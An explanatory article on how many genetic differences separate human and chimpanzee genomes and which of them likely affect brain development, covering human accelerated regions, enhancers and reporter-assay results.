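# How much genetic information separates human from chimpanzee brains

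## What is being counted, and why does the number matter?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a single population of apes that lived roughly six million years ago, and their DNA is still very similar. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* (Suntsova and Buzdin, 2020) reports that single-letter differences make up about 1.23 percent of the sequence, with insertions and deletions adding around 3 percent. The two species differ much more in what they can learn. Nearly every child learns a language within a few years, and people with the same kind of brain invented writing, algebra and particle physics. No chimpanzee has learned a full human language, even when raised in a human home.

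Discover's *The 2% Difference*, an early popular account, appeared four months after researchers announced the chimpanzee genome. Its author, a neurobiologist, thought it reasonable to expect fundamental differences in the DNA behind the two brains, but found that the brains "differ hardly at all in their genetic underpinnings". Geneticists tend to have the opposite problem of too many differences. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (Franchini and Pollard, 2015) describes millions of candidate changes that they have to sort through, many of which probably had little effect on human biology. The total number of differences is therefore less useful than the number that affect how a brain develops and the amount of information those few hold.

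People outside genetics are interested in that number too. If a short list of genetic changes turned an ape's capacity to learn into a human's, the last step to human-level learning may be small, and perhaps people could understand or rebuild it.

### Letters, genes and switches

A genome is the full set of DNA in a cell. DNA has two strands, each a long sequence of four chemical bases, also called letters: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). A always pairs with T, and C with G, so each strand determines the other, and a base pair counts as one letter. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs across 23 chromosomes, according to *Base Pair*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Most cells hold two copies, one from each parent.

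A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template, usually for making a protein. Protein-coding genes make up less than 2 percent of the genome, according to the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS, 2024). Some of the remaining DNA controls the genes. Enhancers, for example, affect when, where and how strongly a gene switches on. One gene may have several enhancers, each active in different tissues, so a change in one can alter the gene's activity in the growing brain but not in the liver.

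HARE5 is an enhancer of this sort, 1,219 letters long, that acts on a gene called *FZD8* in the developing cortex, the brain's outer layer. The human and chimpanzee versions differ by sixteen changes. Franchini and Pollard review an experiment in which Boyd and colleagues put each version into mouse embryos. The human version drove stronger and wider activity in the early cortex. When the team attached each version to the mouse's own *Fzd8* gene, the mice with the human version grew a larger cortex, and their brain precursor cells divided faster.

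### How a difference arises

Genetic differences begin as mutations, which are mostly errors in copying DNA. *Calibrating the Human Mutation Rate via Ancestral Recombination Density in Diploid Genomes* reports that studies of present-day families generally find 1 to 1.2 new mutations per 100 million letters of DNA per generation. A child's two copies of the genome contain about 6 billion letters in total, so each child has some 60 to 70 new mutations.

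Nearly all new mutations disappear. Each starts out in one copy of the genome in one person, and it is usually lost because its few carriers happen not to pass it on. Rarely, a mutation spreads until every member of the species has it. Geneticists call this fixation, and they call the completed replacement of one DNA letter by another a substitution. Natural selection makes fixation more likely if the mutation helps its carriers reproduce, but fixation can also happen by chance alone.

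A short calculation shows how much luck can do. A population of *N* people holds 2*N* copies of any given letter. If each copy mutates with probability μ per generation, the population produces 2*N*μ new mutations at that letter each generation. Suppose they make no difference to survival or reproduction. Then each has the same chance as any other copy of becoming the ancestor of all future copies, which is 1/(2*N*). Multiply the two and *N* drops out:

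2*N*μ × 1/(2*N*) = μ

Neutral substitutions therefore build up at the mutation rate, regardless of population size. Two species that stopped interbreeding six million years ago would differ at many DNA letters even if selection had favoured no changes. This is the main reason to expect that most of the differences have no effect on the brain.

People also differ from one another. NIGMS estimates that any two people share 99.9 percent of their DNA, and that the remaining 0.1 percent comes to about 3.2 million base pairs. A comparison of one human genome with one chimpanzee genome includes some of this variation. Fixed differences are a stricter category, in which all or nearly all humans carry one version and all or nearly all chimpanzees carry another. One of the human changes in HARE5 is not fixed, because it still varies among living people. Fixed differences are the natural place to look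 for the basis of an ability that practically everyone has, such as learning a language, but they may not fully explain it. If thousands of variants each affect a trait very slightly, selection can change the average a lot by making the helpful versions more common, without fixing any of them.

### Which side changed?

When a human has A at some position and a chimpanzee has G, comparing the two doesn't show which lineage changed, but checking a more distant relative usually does. If gorillas also have G, the simplest explanation is that G is the older letter and the change happened in the human lineage. Such a change is called human-derived.

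About half of all single-letter differences should be human-derived, because both lineages have had the same time since the split and have mutated at similar yearly rates. Suntsova and Buzdin call the whole 1.23 percent "human-specific", which overstates the human share about twofold. The even split is an average over very many letters, and rarer kinds of change can be split very unevenly. Of nine large inversions (segments of chromosome that have flipped around) listed in the same review, two happened on the human side and seven on the chimpanzee side. By contrast, *Alu* elements, short sequences that copy themselves around the genome, have made more new insertions in humans, roughly 5,000 against 1,500 in chimpanzees.

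This sorting matters for HARE5 because ten of its sixteen changes occurred in the human lineage and six in the chimpanzee lineage. The mouse experiment therefore doesn't show whether the human enhancer became stronger or the chimpanzee one became weaker. Franchini and Pollard would like the test repeated with a reconstructed ancestral sequence. The same problem applies to the whole genome, where counting only the human changes makes sense if the common ancestor learned about as well as a chimpanzee does now, which seems likely but is an assumption.

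Some of the differences also come from mutations older than the split. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the ancestral population was large, with an effective size of about 198,000. (Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate.) A population that large varies at many positions, and at some of them one version became fixed in humans and the other in chimpanzees after the split. Old variation of this kind also explains why humans are closer to gorillas than to chimpanzees in a considerable fraction of genes, a pattern described in *Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla*, and the gorilla comparison can be misleading at such places.

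### About 240,000 generations

Geneticists estimate when two species split by counting the genetic differences between them, allowing for those older than the split, and dividing by the rate at which new ones accumulate. The main uncertainty is the rate, because comparisons between ape species give estimates about twice as high as studies of present-day families. A slower rate means an older split. Family studies also measure mutations per generation, so the date depends on generation length, because longer generations spread the same mutations over more years.

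This second problem has shifted the date by millions of years. Allendorf and Ryman (2026), in *Generation Length*, object that the widely accepted dates of 4 to 6 million years ago rest on ape generation lengths with no apparent empirical basis. Langergraber and colleagues used genetic parentage tests to measure the ages of chimpanzee and gorilla parents, and estimated that humans and chimpanzees split 7 to 8 million years ago. Yoo and colleagues, working from complete ape genomes, estimate 5.5 to 6.3 million years, and Suntsova and Buzdin give 6.5 to 7.5 million. Fossils don't settle the date either. *Sahelanthropus*, at 6 to 7 million years old, would push the split back if it belonged to the human line, but it may belong to the older line that humans and chimpanzees share.

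Generation length itself is on firmer ground. It means the average age of parents when their offspring are born, and Allendorf and Ryman list 26.95 years for humans and 24.63 for chimpanzees. Taking a round 25 years and a split 6 million years ago:

6,000,000 ÷ 25 = 240,000 generations

If the split was 5.5 million years ago and generations lasted 27 years, there would have been about 204,000 generations. Eight million years at the chimpanzee generation length gives about 325,000, and *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* uses 350,000, from 7 million years at 20 years each. Even that is less than 50% above 240,000, a small error compared with the uncertainty about which DNA changes affect the brain.

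### What a bit is

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Suppose someone hides a coin under one of eight cups. You can find it with three yes-or-no questions, each halving the number of cups it could be under, so specifying its position takes three bits. In general, choosing among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. A DNA letter is one of four options, so it takes two bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters and therefore takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

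Predictable letters carry less information. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that it carries only about 1 bit per letter, the value Michael Nielsen uses in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. DNA is partly predictable too, so spelling out a whole sequence takes at most two bits per letter.

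### The two brains

Human and chimpanzee brains are broadly alike. Both have the six-layered neocortex shared by all living mammals, which Franchini's *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* (2021) dates to at least 200 million years ago. The human brain has roughly four times the volume, according to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), and about 86 billion neurons to the chimpanzee's 28 billion, according to Franchini and Pollard. It also takes longer to develop. One possible contributor is *SRGAP2C*, a shortened extra copy of a gene; the copy arose in the human lineage. Its protein blocks the original gene's protein, and Suntsova and Buzdin suggest, based on experiments in mouse embryos, that this made neurons in the human cortex take longer to mature.

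People disagree about whether the brain's size or its design matters more. Yudkowsky, who writes about machine intelligence, thinks that most of the gap is "almost certainly algorithmic". He argues that organ size can evolve quickly, so *Homo sapiens* would have evolved much sooner if all it took was enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative with a brain not much bigger than an ape's. He infers this from how long evolution took, and his argument can't be used to work out how many changes were involved.

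### From a small difference to a simple step

Nielsen starts from a difference of about 125 million base pairs between humans and chimpanzees and allows two bits for each, which makes 250 million bits. Nobody knows what share of this concerns the brain, so he assumes half, "for the sake of argument". The resulting 125 million bits would fill about 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. But he estimates that even a coarse description of every connection in a human brain would need about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times as many. He concludes that the genome can specify only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, and that people working together ought to be able to understand them.

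The argument has three steps, and each could be wrong independently of the others. The first is the count. Nielsen's 125 million letters include changes on the chimpanzee side and many neutral ones, and his assumption that half concern the brain is a placeholder, so the true number could be far smaller. The second is the conversion to bits. Two bits can specify the new letter but not its position in the genome, and a list of edits is useless without the positions.

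The last inference, from few bits to simplicity, is the hardest to check. The bits measure what someone would have to add to a chimpanzee genome to get a human one. A programmer can transform what a large program does by changing a few lines, and the program is still large. Nielsen grants that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what humans and chimpanzees have in common, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the 125 million bits. If he is wrong, a small number would still mean that the final step was short for a lineage that already had an ape's brain, but we could infer little from it about how hard human-level learning is to build from nothing.

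## How many DNA letters differ between the two species?

Nielsen's 125 million letters are about 4 percent of the genome. Other published figures range from about 1 percent to well over 10, mostly because people count different things. To compare two genomes, a program first aligns them, matching stretches of one with the corresponding stretches of the other. Counting only the mismatched letters within aligned stretches gives figures near 1 percent. Adding letters that have no partner, because one species gained or lost a piece of DNA, gives 4 or 5 percent. Figures above 10 percent also include regions that the program can't align reliably because they have changed too much or consist of many near-identical repeats.

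### The 2005 count

Suntsova and Buzdin trace the 1 percent figure to early comparisons that covered only protein-coding DNA, made before the chimpanzee genome was sequenced. An international consortium published the first draft of the whole chimpanzee genome in 2005, using blood from a male named Clint. NHGRI's *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005) reports about 35 million single-letter differences in the sequence that the species share, and another 5 million sites where one lineage gained or lost DNA.

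Mismatches were seven times as numerous as insertions and deletions, but the insertions and deletions account for more of the difference, about 3 percent compared with 1.23 percent. A review, *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, puts the total length of the insertions and deletions at about 90 million letters, an average of 18 each. Adding the 35 million mismatches gives 125 million letters, the total Nielsen starts from, but only 40 million separate changes.

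Some of the 35 million differences are variation within one species rather than fixed differences between the two. In a population of steady size, the number of letters at which one genome carries a new version that some others lack equals, on average, the number of differences between two genomes. Two people differ at about 0.1 percent of letters, so human variation accounts for about 0.1 of the 1.23 percent. Chimpanzees vary about 1.7 times as much, according to later measurements by Yoo and colleagues, so their variation accounts for nearly 0.2. That leaves roughly 1 percent, or 27 million letters, as fixed differences. This rough estimate could easily be off by a few million, since neither population has stayed the same size.

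The estimate also depends on the method used to compare the genomes. *MUMmer4*, a paper introducing an alignment program, reports a difference of 1.93 percent between later versions of the two genomes. The program aligned 2.78 billion letters, compared with the consortium's 2.4 billion, and its figure probably includes more of the small insertions and deletions.

### The complete genomes of 2025

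The 2005 draft of the chimpanzee genome had several thousand gaps, although the study's lead author called the result "a nearly complete catalog" of the genetic changes in the Broad Institute's press release, *Comparison of human and chimpanzee genomes reveals striking similarities and differences*. The researchers had also used the human genome as a template in the final stages of assembly, which concealed some real differences, as Suntsova and Buzdin point out. Yoo and colleagues largely removed both problems in 2025 by assembling more than 99 percent of the genomes of six ape species to the same standard as the best human genome.

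The number of single-letter differences hardly changed. In one of the alignments in the supplement by Yoo and colleagues, 88.96 percent of the human autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y) aligned one-to-one with the chimpanzee genome, and 87.78 percent also matched letter for letter. The difference, 1.18 percent of 2.9 billion letters, is about 34 million mismatches, or 1.33 percent of the aligned sequence. Two more alignments, made with a different program, give nearly the same rate. A third method gives a somewhat higher rate. The supplement prints it as 0.15 to 0.16 percent, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 1.5 to 1.6 percent, since the supplement also gives 0.16 percent for two human genomes.

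The amount of sequence without a match in the other genome grew. Yoo and colleagues measure this separately as "gap divergence", the share of positions in one genome that don't align to the other. They report that 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome failed to align or didn't fit a simple one-to-one alignment. That range covers all the apes, and the highest figure comes from comparing humans with gorillas. For humans and chimpanzees, the three alignments leave 11, 14 and 15 percent of the human autosomes without a one-to-one match. Changing only the software therefore shifts the result by up to 4 percentage points, while the single-letter rate stays the same.

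Much of the unpaired sequence has little to do with the difference between species. When Yoo and colleagues aligned a second human genome to the first, 6.8 percent of the autosomes lacked a one-to-one partner in one alignment, compared with 11 percent for the chimpanzee. In the other alignment, the figures were 11 percent for the second human and 15 percent for the chimpanzee. Either way, the chimpanzee figure is only about 4 percentage points higher. Subtracting the human figure isn't exact, because a region can vary among people and also differ between the species, but 15 percent is not the amount of DNA that makes humans different from chimpanzees.

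This sequence is hard to pair because of where it lies. Yoo and colleagues catalogued the structurally divergent regions of each ape lineage, which total 327 million letters on average, or 10 percent of the genome. Many are in centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that the cell pulls on when it divides, or in blocks of repeats near the chromosome tips. Most chimpanzee chromosomes have such blocks, made mainly of a repeat that humans lack. Other divergent regions are on the short arms of a few chromosomes, where almost nothing aligns uniquely between species. There, even the two copies of one person's genome can best match different chromosomes.

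Some of the hard-to-align DNA contains genes. Segmental duplications are long stretches of DNA with two or more nearly identical copies, and they are common where chromosomes have broken and rejoined. Evan Eichler, one of the project's senior authors, told Gray (2025), in *Six ape genomes sequenced telomere-to-telomere*, that the team was finding hundreds of protein-coding genes in these duplications that are unique to each ape species. A few of the human ones affect brain growth, so these regions can't be dismissed as irrelevant.

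### Counting letters and counting mutations

Suppose a copying error in one early human duplicated a stretch of a million letters, and the longer chromosome eventually spread to everyone. Humans would now have a million letters with no separate counterpart in the chimpanzee genome. Counted in letters, they would add about 0.03 percentage points to the difference between the species, as much as a million substitutions would, even though they came from a single mutation. A hundred such mutations would add 100 million unpaired letters, about three times the number of all single-letter differences.

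One or a few mutations can delete or move many DNA letters. Suntsova and Buzdin describe at least 492 deletions in the human lineage that happened when two *Alu* elements recombined and the DNA between them was lost. Together, these deletions removed about 400,000 letters, or about 800 each. In gorillas, Yoo and colleagues found a segment of 4.8 million letters in a new place on its chromosome, probably moved there by three successive inversions.

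The percentages above 10 therefore measure how much sequence lacks a clear match in the other species, and they can't be converted into a number of mutations. There are far fewer large events than single-letter changes. One comparison of independently assembled ape genomes, which Suntsova and Buzdin review, found 17,789 fixed structural changes specific to humans (11,897 insertions and 5,892 deletions). Better assemblies have probably added to that list, especially in repetitive regions, but it would have to grow several hundredfold to match the millions of single-letter changes. The length of an event is also a poor guide to its importance, because a long duplication may add a working gene or just a few thousand more copies of a repeat.

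### How many differences should chance produce?

Neutral substitutions build up at the mutation rate μ. Two lineages that have been separate for *t* generations should therefore differ at a fraction 2μ*t* of their letters from new mutations alone.

Other differences are older than the split. Take the copy of some letter in a living human and the corresponding copy in a living chimpanzee, and trace both back to the time when the species separated. They will usually arrive at two different copies in the ancestral population, which already had separate histories. In a population of *N*, two copies had a 1/(2*N*) chance of descending from the same copy one generation earlier. On average, you would have to go back another 2*N* generations to find their common ancestor. Mutations along both of these lines add 2 × 2*N* × μ, and the expected difference per letter is:

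2μ*t* + 4*N*μ

Yoo and colleagues assume 1.25 mutations per 100 million letters per generation and generations of 24.5 years. The middle of their range for the split, 5.9 million years ago, is then about 241,000 generations back, and they put the ancestral population at 198,000. With those numbers:

- mutations since the split: 2 × 0.0000000125 × 241,000 = 0.60 percent
- differences older than the split: 4 × 198,000 × 0.0000000125 = 0.99 percent

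Neutral mutations would produce differences between humans and chimpanzees at about 1.6 percent of single DNA letters. The measured difference is 1.3 to 1.6 percent, about the same or slightly less.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the check is partly circular. Yoo and colleagues inferred both the split date and the population size from these same genomes, using the same mutation rate. A lower rate would have given them an older split and a larger population, but almost the same predicted total. Outside evidence from studies of families supports a mutation rate close to the assumed one, but the rate and the date alone account for a difference of only 0.6 percent, a little under half of the measured 1.33 percent. Even a split 325,000 generations ago, near the top of the published range, would raise that to only 0.8 percent.

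The rest depends on the ancestral apes having been very genetically diverse. Two copies of the genome in that population would have differed at about 1 percent of letters, while two copies of the gorilla genome, the most varied in the comparison, differ at 0.58 percent. There is separate evidence for this much variation. Yoo and colleagues infer that the family tree of the DNA differs from the family tree of the species across an average of 39.5 percent of the autosomes. Old variation causes these mismatches, and a large population keeps more of it.

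Mutation and chance can plausibly account for most of the differences, but selection could still have favoured hundreds of thousands of them. One percent of 34 million is 340,000 differences, and the calculation isn't accurate even to within 10 percent, so an excess of that size wouldn't be visible in the total. To find the changes that matter, geneticists have to look at which letters changed.

### Changes on the human side

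About half of the 34 million differences, or 17 million, should have arisen in the human lineage. Nazaretyan, Rentzsch and Kircher (2025), in *varCADD*, directly count the human-lineage changes that all or nearly all humans now carry, and find 14,011,297 single-letter changes and 1,688,847 insertions and deletions. The count comes from the training data of CADD, a program that predicts which mutations are harmful. Harmful mutations seldom spread through a species, so CADD's developers use the changes that spread as examples of mostly harmless mutations.

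The two approaches agree well. Human variation should account for nearly 3 million of the 17 million, which leaves about 14 million.

The exact number depends on what "nearly" fixed means. According to *Predicting variant deleteriousness in non-human species*, which adapts CADD to mice, the original CADD includes any change that more than 95 percent of human copies carry. At exactly 95 percent, about one person in ten would still have at least one copy of the old letter. *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* uses a threshold of 99.99 percent, which would make the count smaller. But CADD predates the complete ape genomes, so its list leaves out changes in sequence that earlier assemblies lacked.

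Using a single genome to stand for all humans can cause much larger errors in some studies. Yoo and colleagues listed 3,268 stretches of human DNA that changed exceptionally fast, with at least 29 mutations in 500 letters. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with seven more human genome copies and counted only changes older than the common ancestor of the sampled humans. The list shrank to 1,596, partly because of changes in the alignment. None of the added copies came from African populations, so the list may still include stretches that meet the threshold only because of variation among humans. A search for extremes is more vulnerable to this problem than the genome-wide count of 14 million, because it tends to pick out places where variation within the species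 has raised the number of differences.

### Changes in constrained sequence

Most of the 14 million changes probably fell in DNA where one letter works as well as another. Geneticists look for the exceptions by comparing many species. Over tens of millions of years, mutations occur at nearly every position, so a letter that is still the same in almost every species has probably lasted because animals with a different letter there left fewer descendants. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calls this a survivorship bias. Programs such as phyloP estimate how fast a letter would change without selection and test whether it has changed significantly more slowly, as *The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome* explains.

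Estimates of how much of the genome is constrained differ severalfold. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds 157 million letters, or 5.1 percent of the human genome, in stretches that primates have preserved. When letters are tested one at a time, 3.1 percent pass the threshold in primates and 7.1 percent in a wider set of 240 mammals. The mammals are separated by much more evolutionary time, which makes slow change easier to detect, so the lower primate figure doesn't mean that less of the genome matters to primates. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* estimates that about 13 percent is at least somewhat constrained, but only 3.5 percent passes its strict test for single letters. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) instead bases its estimate on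 sequence that has had fewer insertions and deletions than expected.

A much looser definition includes all noncoding DNA except the parts that look inactive in cells. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* uses a definition like this and gets about 1,230 million letters, many of which probably have no function.

If the 14 million human changes had fallen evenly across the genome, each definition would catch this many:

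| Sequence counted | Share of genome | Human single-letter changes, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters constrained in primates | 3.1% | 430,000 |
| Single letters constrained in mammals, strict test | 3.5% | 490,000 |
| Stretches constrained in primates | 5.1% | 710,000 |
| Sequence with too few insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 1.1 million |
| Sequence under any constraint in mammals | about 13% | 1.8 million |
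| Noncoding DNA that doesn't look inactive | about 40% | 5.6 million |

The first five counts are too high because constrained sequence, by definition, changes slowly. If the primate stretches had changed at half the neutral rate, they would contain about 360,000 human changes instead of 710,000. A few stretches, such as human accelerated regions, hardly changed in other animals and then changed quickly in humans, but they are too small to affect the total. Several hundred thousand seems a fair estimate for fixed single-letter changes in constrained sequence on the human side, and insertions and deletions might add another tenth. In 2005, NHGRI gave a higher limit of up to 3 million differences in functional DNA across both lineages, so the human half would be 1.5 million.

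The estimate could also be too low, because DNA that gained a function recently hasn't had time to show constraint. Rands and colleagues found that noncoding constrained sequence turns over quickly, with closely related species sharing more of it than distant ones. Luo and colleagues report that many of the fast-changing human regions act as enhancers that evolved from previously neutral DNA. The first five rows of the table would omit such changes, and the last would include them without distinguishing them from millions of others.

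Constraint also doesn't distinguish between organs, so a letter that matters only to the liver counts as much as one that matters to the cortex. But it does give some idea of where the important letters are. Protein-coding DNA makes up less than 2 percent of the genome, so well over half of the 157 million letters in constrained primate stretches must lie outside it. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds that gene-controlling DNA is significantly overrepresented in those stretches.

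## How many changes in gene control affect the developing brain?

Only some of the several hundred thousand human changes in constrained DNA are likely to matter to the brain, and geneticists expect most of those to be in enhancers. One reason is that human and chimpanzee protein-coding sequences are 99 percent identical, according to Song, Greenberg and colleagues in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*. Another is that enhancers and other control sequences give mutations more places to occur. Franchini and Pollard report that conserved noncoding DNA has more than twice as many letters as protein-coding DNA.

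A mutation in a protein can also do harm, because it takes effect in every tissue that makes the protein. If it helps the cortex but damages the gut, selection will probably remove it. A mutation in an enhancer that works only in the embryonic cortex doesn't carry this risk. Song and colleagues report that in several groups of vertebrates, more than 80 percent of adaptive DNA changes are noncoding, and that their effects can be as large as those of protein changes. Nobody has measured the noncoding share for the human brain. A few altered proteins and duplicated genes also affect the brain.

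### Human accelerated regions

To find human accelerated regions, or HARs, researchers align the genomes of many species and pick out short stretches that are nearly the same in all the nonhuman ones. From the rate of change in those species, they calculate how many substitutions the human lineage should have gained in each stretch since the split from chimpanzees. A stretch with significantly more substitutions than expected is a HAR.

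HAR1, the best-known example, is 118 letters long. Chimpanzees and chickens, whose last common ancestor lived roughly 300 million years ago, differ at only two of those letters. *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA* gives 18 human substitutions, compared with an expected 0.27. Researchers checked 24 people and found that all 18 were fixed. If substitutions occurred independently at the expected rate, the chance of 18 would be about 1 in 10²⁶.

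HAR1 changed faster than before, but the changes may not have been useful. All 18 changes replaced an A or a T with a C or a G. When paired chromosomes exchange DNA in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the cell repairs mismatched letters with a slight preference for C and G. These letters can therefore spread through a species even if they don't benefit it, a process called GC-biased gene conversion. In *Machine learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment*, Whalen, Inoue and colleagues (2023) estimate that about 20 percent of HARs show the pattern this process produces.

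HAR1 isn't known to be an enhancer either. Cells in the fetal neocortex copy it into an RNA molecule that doesn't code for a protein. Franchini and Pollard wrote in 2015 that nobody had found a clear effect of its mutations on the body or brain. Including HAR1 in a count could therefore add 18 letters without adding any known difference.

The number of HARs depends on which species researchers compare and how they define conservation. Song and colleagues cite an early combined list of 3,171, a later comparison with 240 other mammals that found 312, and another, with many more primates, that found 1,674. An average HAR is 266 letters long and has about 1.7 human-specific substitutions per 100 letters, compared with 0.2 for chimpanzees, according to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*. That is about 4.5 human changes per region, so 3,000 HARs would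 contain about 13,500, or 0.1 percent of the 14 million fixed single-letter changes on the human side. By these counts, HARs are a tiny portion of the difference between the two genomes, although a University of California, San Francisco news release by Gadye, *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, calls them "a big portion of the 1% difference."

HARs interest brain researchers because many are near genes for brain development. Whalen and colleagues found chemical signs of activity in human brain tissue at 1,846 of 2,645 HARs. They found such signs in other tissues at only 935, from a similar number of datasets. In *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025) linked 1,590 HARs to 2,963 genes that the HARs probably control in both human and chimpanzee neural stem cells.

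But chimpanzees and other primates have roughly as many accelerated regions as humans do, and these also cluster near genes for brain development, as Whalen and Pollard (2022) note in *Enhancer Function and Evolutionary Roles of Human Accelerated Regions*. A long list of fast-changing regions near brain genes therefore can't by itself explain why humans learn so much more.

Researchers identify human-gained enhancers by their activity instead of their sequence. At active enhancers, the proteins that DNA wraps around carry certain chemical marks. Researchers compare these marks in developing brain tissue from humans and other species, and call a region a human-gained enhancer if its marks are new or stronger in humans. *Human evolved regulatory elements modulate genes involved in cortical expansion* finds that HARs and human-gained enhancers act on different genes, so neither list can replace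 the other.

Many of these comparisons use macaques, because researchers can rarely obtain developing tissue from chimpanzees. *De novo human brain enhancers created by single-nucleotide mutations*, for example, uses a deep-learning model to identify single-letter DNA changes that created enhancers found in humans but not in macaques. Macaques split from the human lineage about 28 million years ago, well before chimpanzees did, so chimpanzees may share some of these enhancers.

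### How a reporter assay works

A reporter assay attaches a piece of DNA to a gene whose activity is easy to measure. In the older version, researchers put this DNA into mouse embryos, often using a gene that turns tissue blue when stained. The blue areas show where the piece of DNA acts as an enhancer. According to Whalen and Pollard, researchers had tested 74 HARs in mouse or zebrafish embryos by 2022. Fifty were active somewhere in the embryo, 19 of them in the brain. Researchers had tested both the human and chimpanzee versions of 27 HARs, and the two versions differed in activity for nine of them.

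Embryos are slow and expensive to work with, so most of the counts come from massively parallel reporter assays, which test thousands of sequences at once:

1. A machine makes short DNA fragments, including the human and chimpanzee versions of each region.
2. Researchers attach each fragment to a reporter gene, along with a barcode, a short sequence that identifies the fragment.
3. They put the whole collection into cells, often with a modified virus that inserts it into the cells' DNA.
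4. If a fragment works as an enhancer, the cells make many RNA copies of its barcode.
5. Researchers count the RNA copies and divide by the number of DNA copies, since some fragments enter more cells than others.

If the human version yields 300 RNA copies from 100 DNA copies and the chimpanzee version yields 150, the human version is twice as active.

Whalen and colleagues tested 714 HARs this way in neural progenitor cells, the dividing cells that give rise to neurons. The usable results came from the cells of two humans and one chimpanzee, with 18 measurements per sequence. The team called a HAR active if either version beat the median of a set of positive controls in at least half the measurements. By that standard, 293 were active. In 159 of them the two versions differed significantly, with the human version stronger in 70 and weaker in 89. (Some lists give this experiment under the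 name of Hane Ryu, one of its lead authors, so it is easy to count twice.)

The species of the cell made almost no difference to a HAR's activity, so a human HAR was about as active in chimpanzee cells as in human ones. This suggests that differences in activity come from the HAR's own DNA sequence, and that the cells of both species supply much the same proteins to act on it. This makes the changes easier to count, because each enhancer can be considered largely on its own.

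Uebbing and colleagues, whose experiment Whalen and Pollard review, tested many more regions. They included 1,363 HARs and 3,027 human-gained enhancers, which together contain 32,776 human-specific substitutions. Comparing whole regions doesn't show which DNA letters matter, and some of the differences arose in the chimpanzee lineage, so the team also tested individual human letters and combinations of them.

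Weiss, Harshman and colleagues (2021), in *The cis-regulatory effects of modern human-specific variants*, tested 14,042 DNA letters at which modern humans differ from Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups. They used embryonic stem cells, neural progenitors and bone cells. Their study is a useful comparison because they didn't select these letters for conservation or brain activity. The table also includes a large HAR study by Girskis and colleagues. Figures marked "about" come from the rounded percentages in Whalen and Pollard's review.

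| Study | Sequences tested | Active | Versions differ | Share of all tested that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whalen and colleagues | 714 HARs | 293 | 159 | 22% |
| Girskis and colleagues | 3,132 HARs | about 1,530 | about 940 | 30% |
| Uebbing and colleagues | 1,363 HARs | about 160 | about 46 | 3% |
| Uebbing and colleagues | 3,027 human-gained enhancers | about 1,030 | about 360 | 12% |
| Weiss and colleagues | 14,042 modern-human changes | 1,791 | 407 | 3% |

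Estimates of the share of HARs whose human and chimpanzee versions differ in activity range from 3 to 30 percent. Out of 3,000 HARs, about 100 to 900 would therefore have altered activity in neural cells. At 4.5 human changes per region, that would be about 450 to 4,000 changes, though some of these probably have no effect.

The studies also disagree about which regions are active. Whalen and Pollard found that, of the 441 HARs tested in all three HAR studies, 113 were active in at least two studies and 18 were active in all three. They describe this agreement as moderate, but it may be weaker than that. The three studies found 41, 49 and 12 percent of HARs active. If their results were unrelated, about 115 of the 441 would be active in at least two studies and 11 in all three by chance.

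The same calculation for regions whose versions differ gives an expected 35 regions on at least two lists and one on all three. The actual numbers are 37 and four. Only the overlap among all three studies is clearly above chance, and it involves only four regions. The rates for these 441 HARs could differ from those for the full sets, which would change the expected numbers.

Some evidence supports these measurements. Repeated measurements in Whalen and colleagues' experiment agreed closely, and HARs that were active in their cells were more likely to be active in the brains of mouse embryos. A different kind of reporter assay confirmed the direction of the species difference for six of the nine HARs they tested. The studies used different cells, DNA fragments and thresholds, and an enhancer may well be active under one set of conditions but not another. Still, a single positive result is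 weak evidence that a particular HAR affects the brain.

### Changes that offset one another

Whalen and colleagues also used Sei, a deep-learning model that predicts from a DNA sequence how active it will be in different tissues. They gave it the single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees in 2,645 HARs, one at a time. The number of differences with a large predicted effect depended heavily on the cutoff. For brain enhancer activity, 2,121 differences had a larger predicted effect than the average common variant in living people, 1,226 than the average new mutation in healthy people, and 61 than the average disease-causing mutation.

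In 43 percent of human accelerated regions (HARs), at least one changed letter raised the predicted activity of some kind of enhancer and another lowered it, each by more than a common variant typically would. The researchers had expected the changes within one HAR to push its activity in the same direction. The share fell to 3 percent when the cutoff was the effect of an average disease mutation. By the looser standard, 14 percent of HARs had offsetting changes for enhancers in the developing brain. The excess over chance was statistically significant, but not strongly so (p = 0.03).

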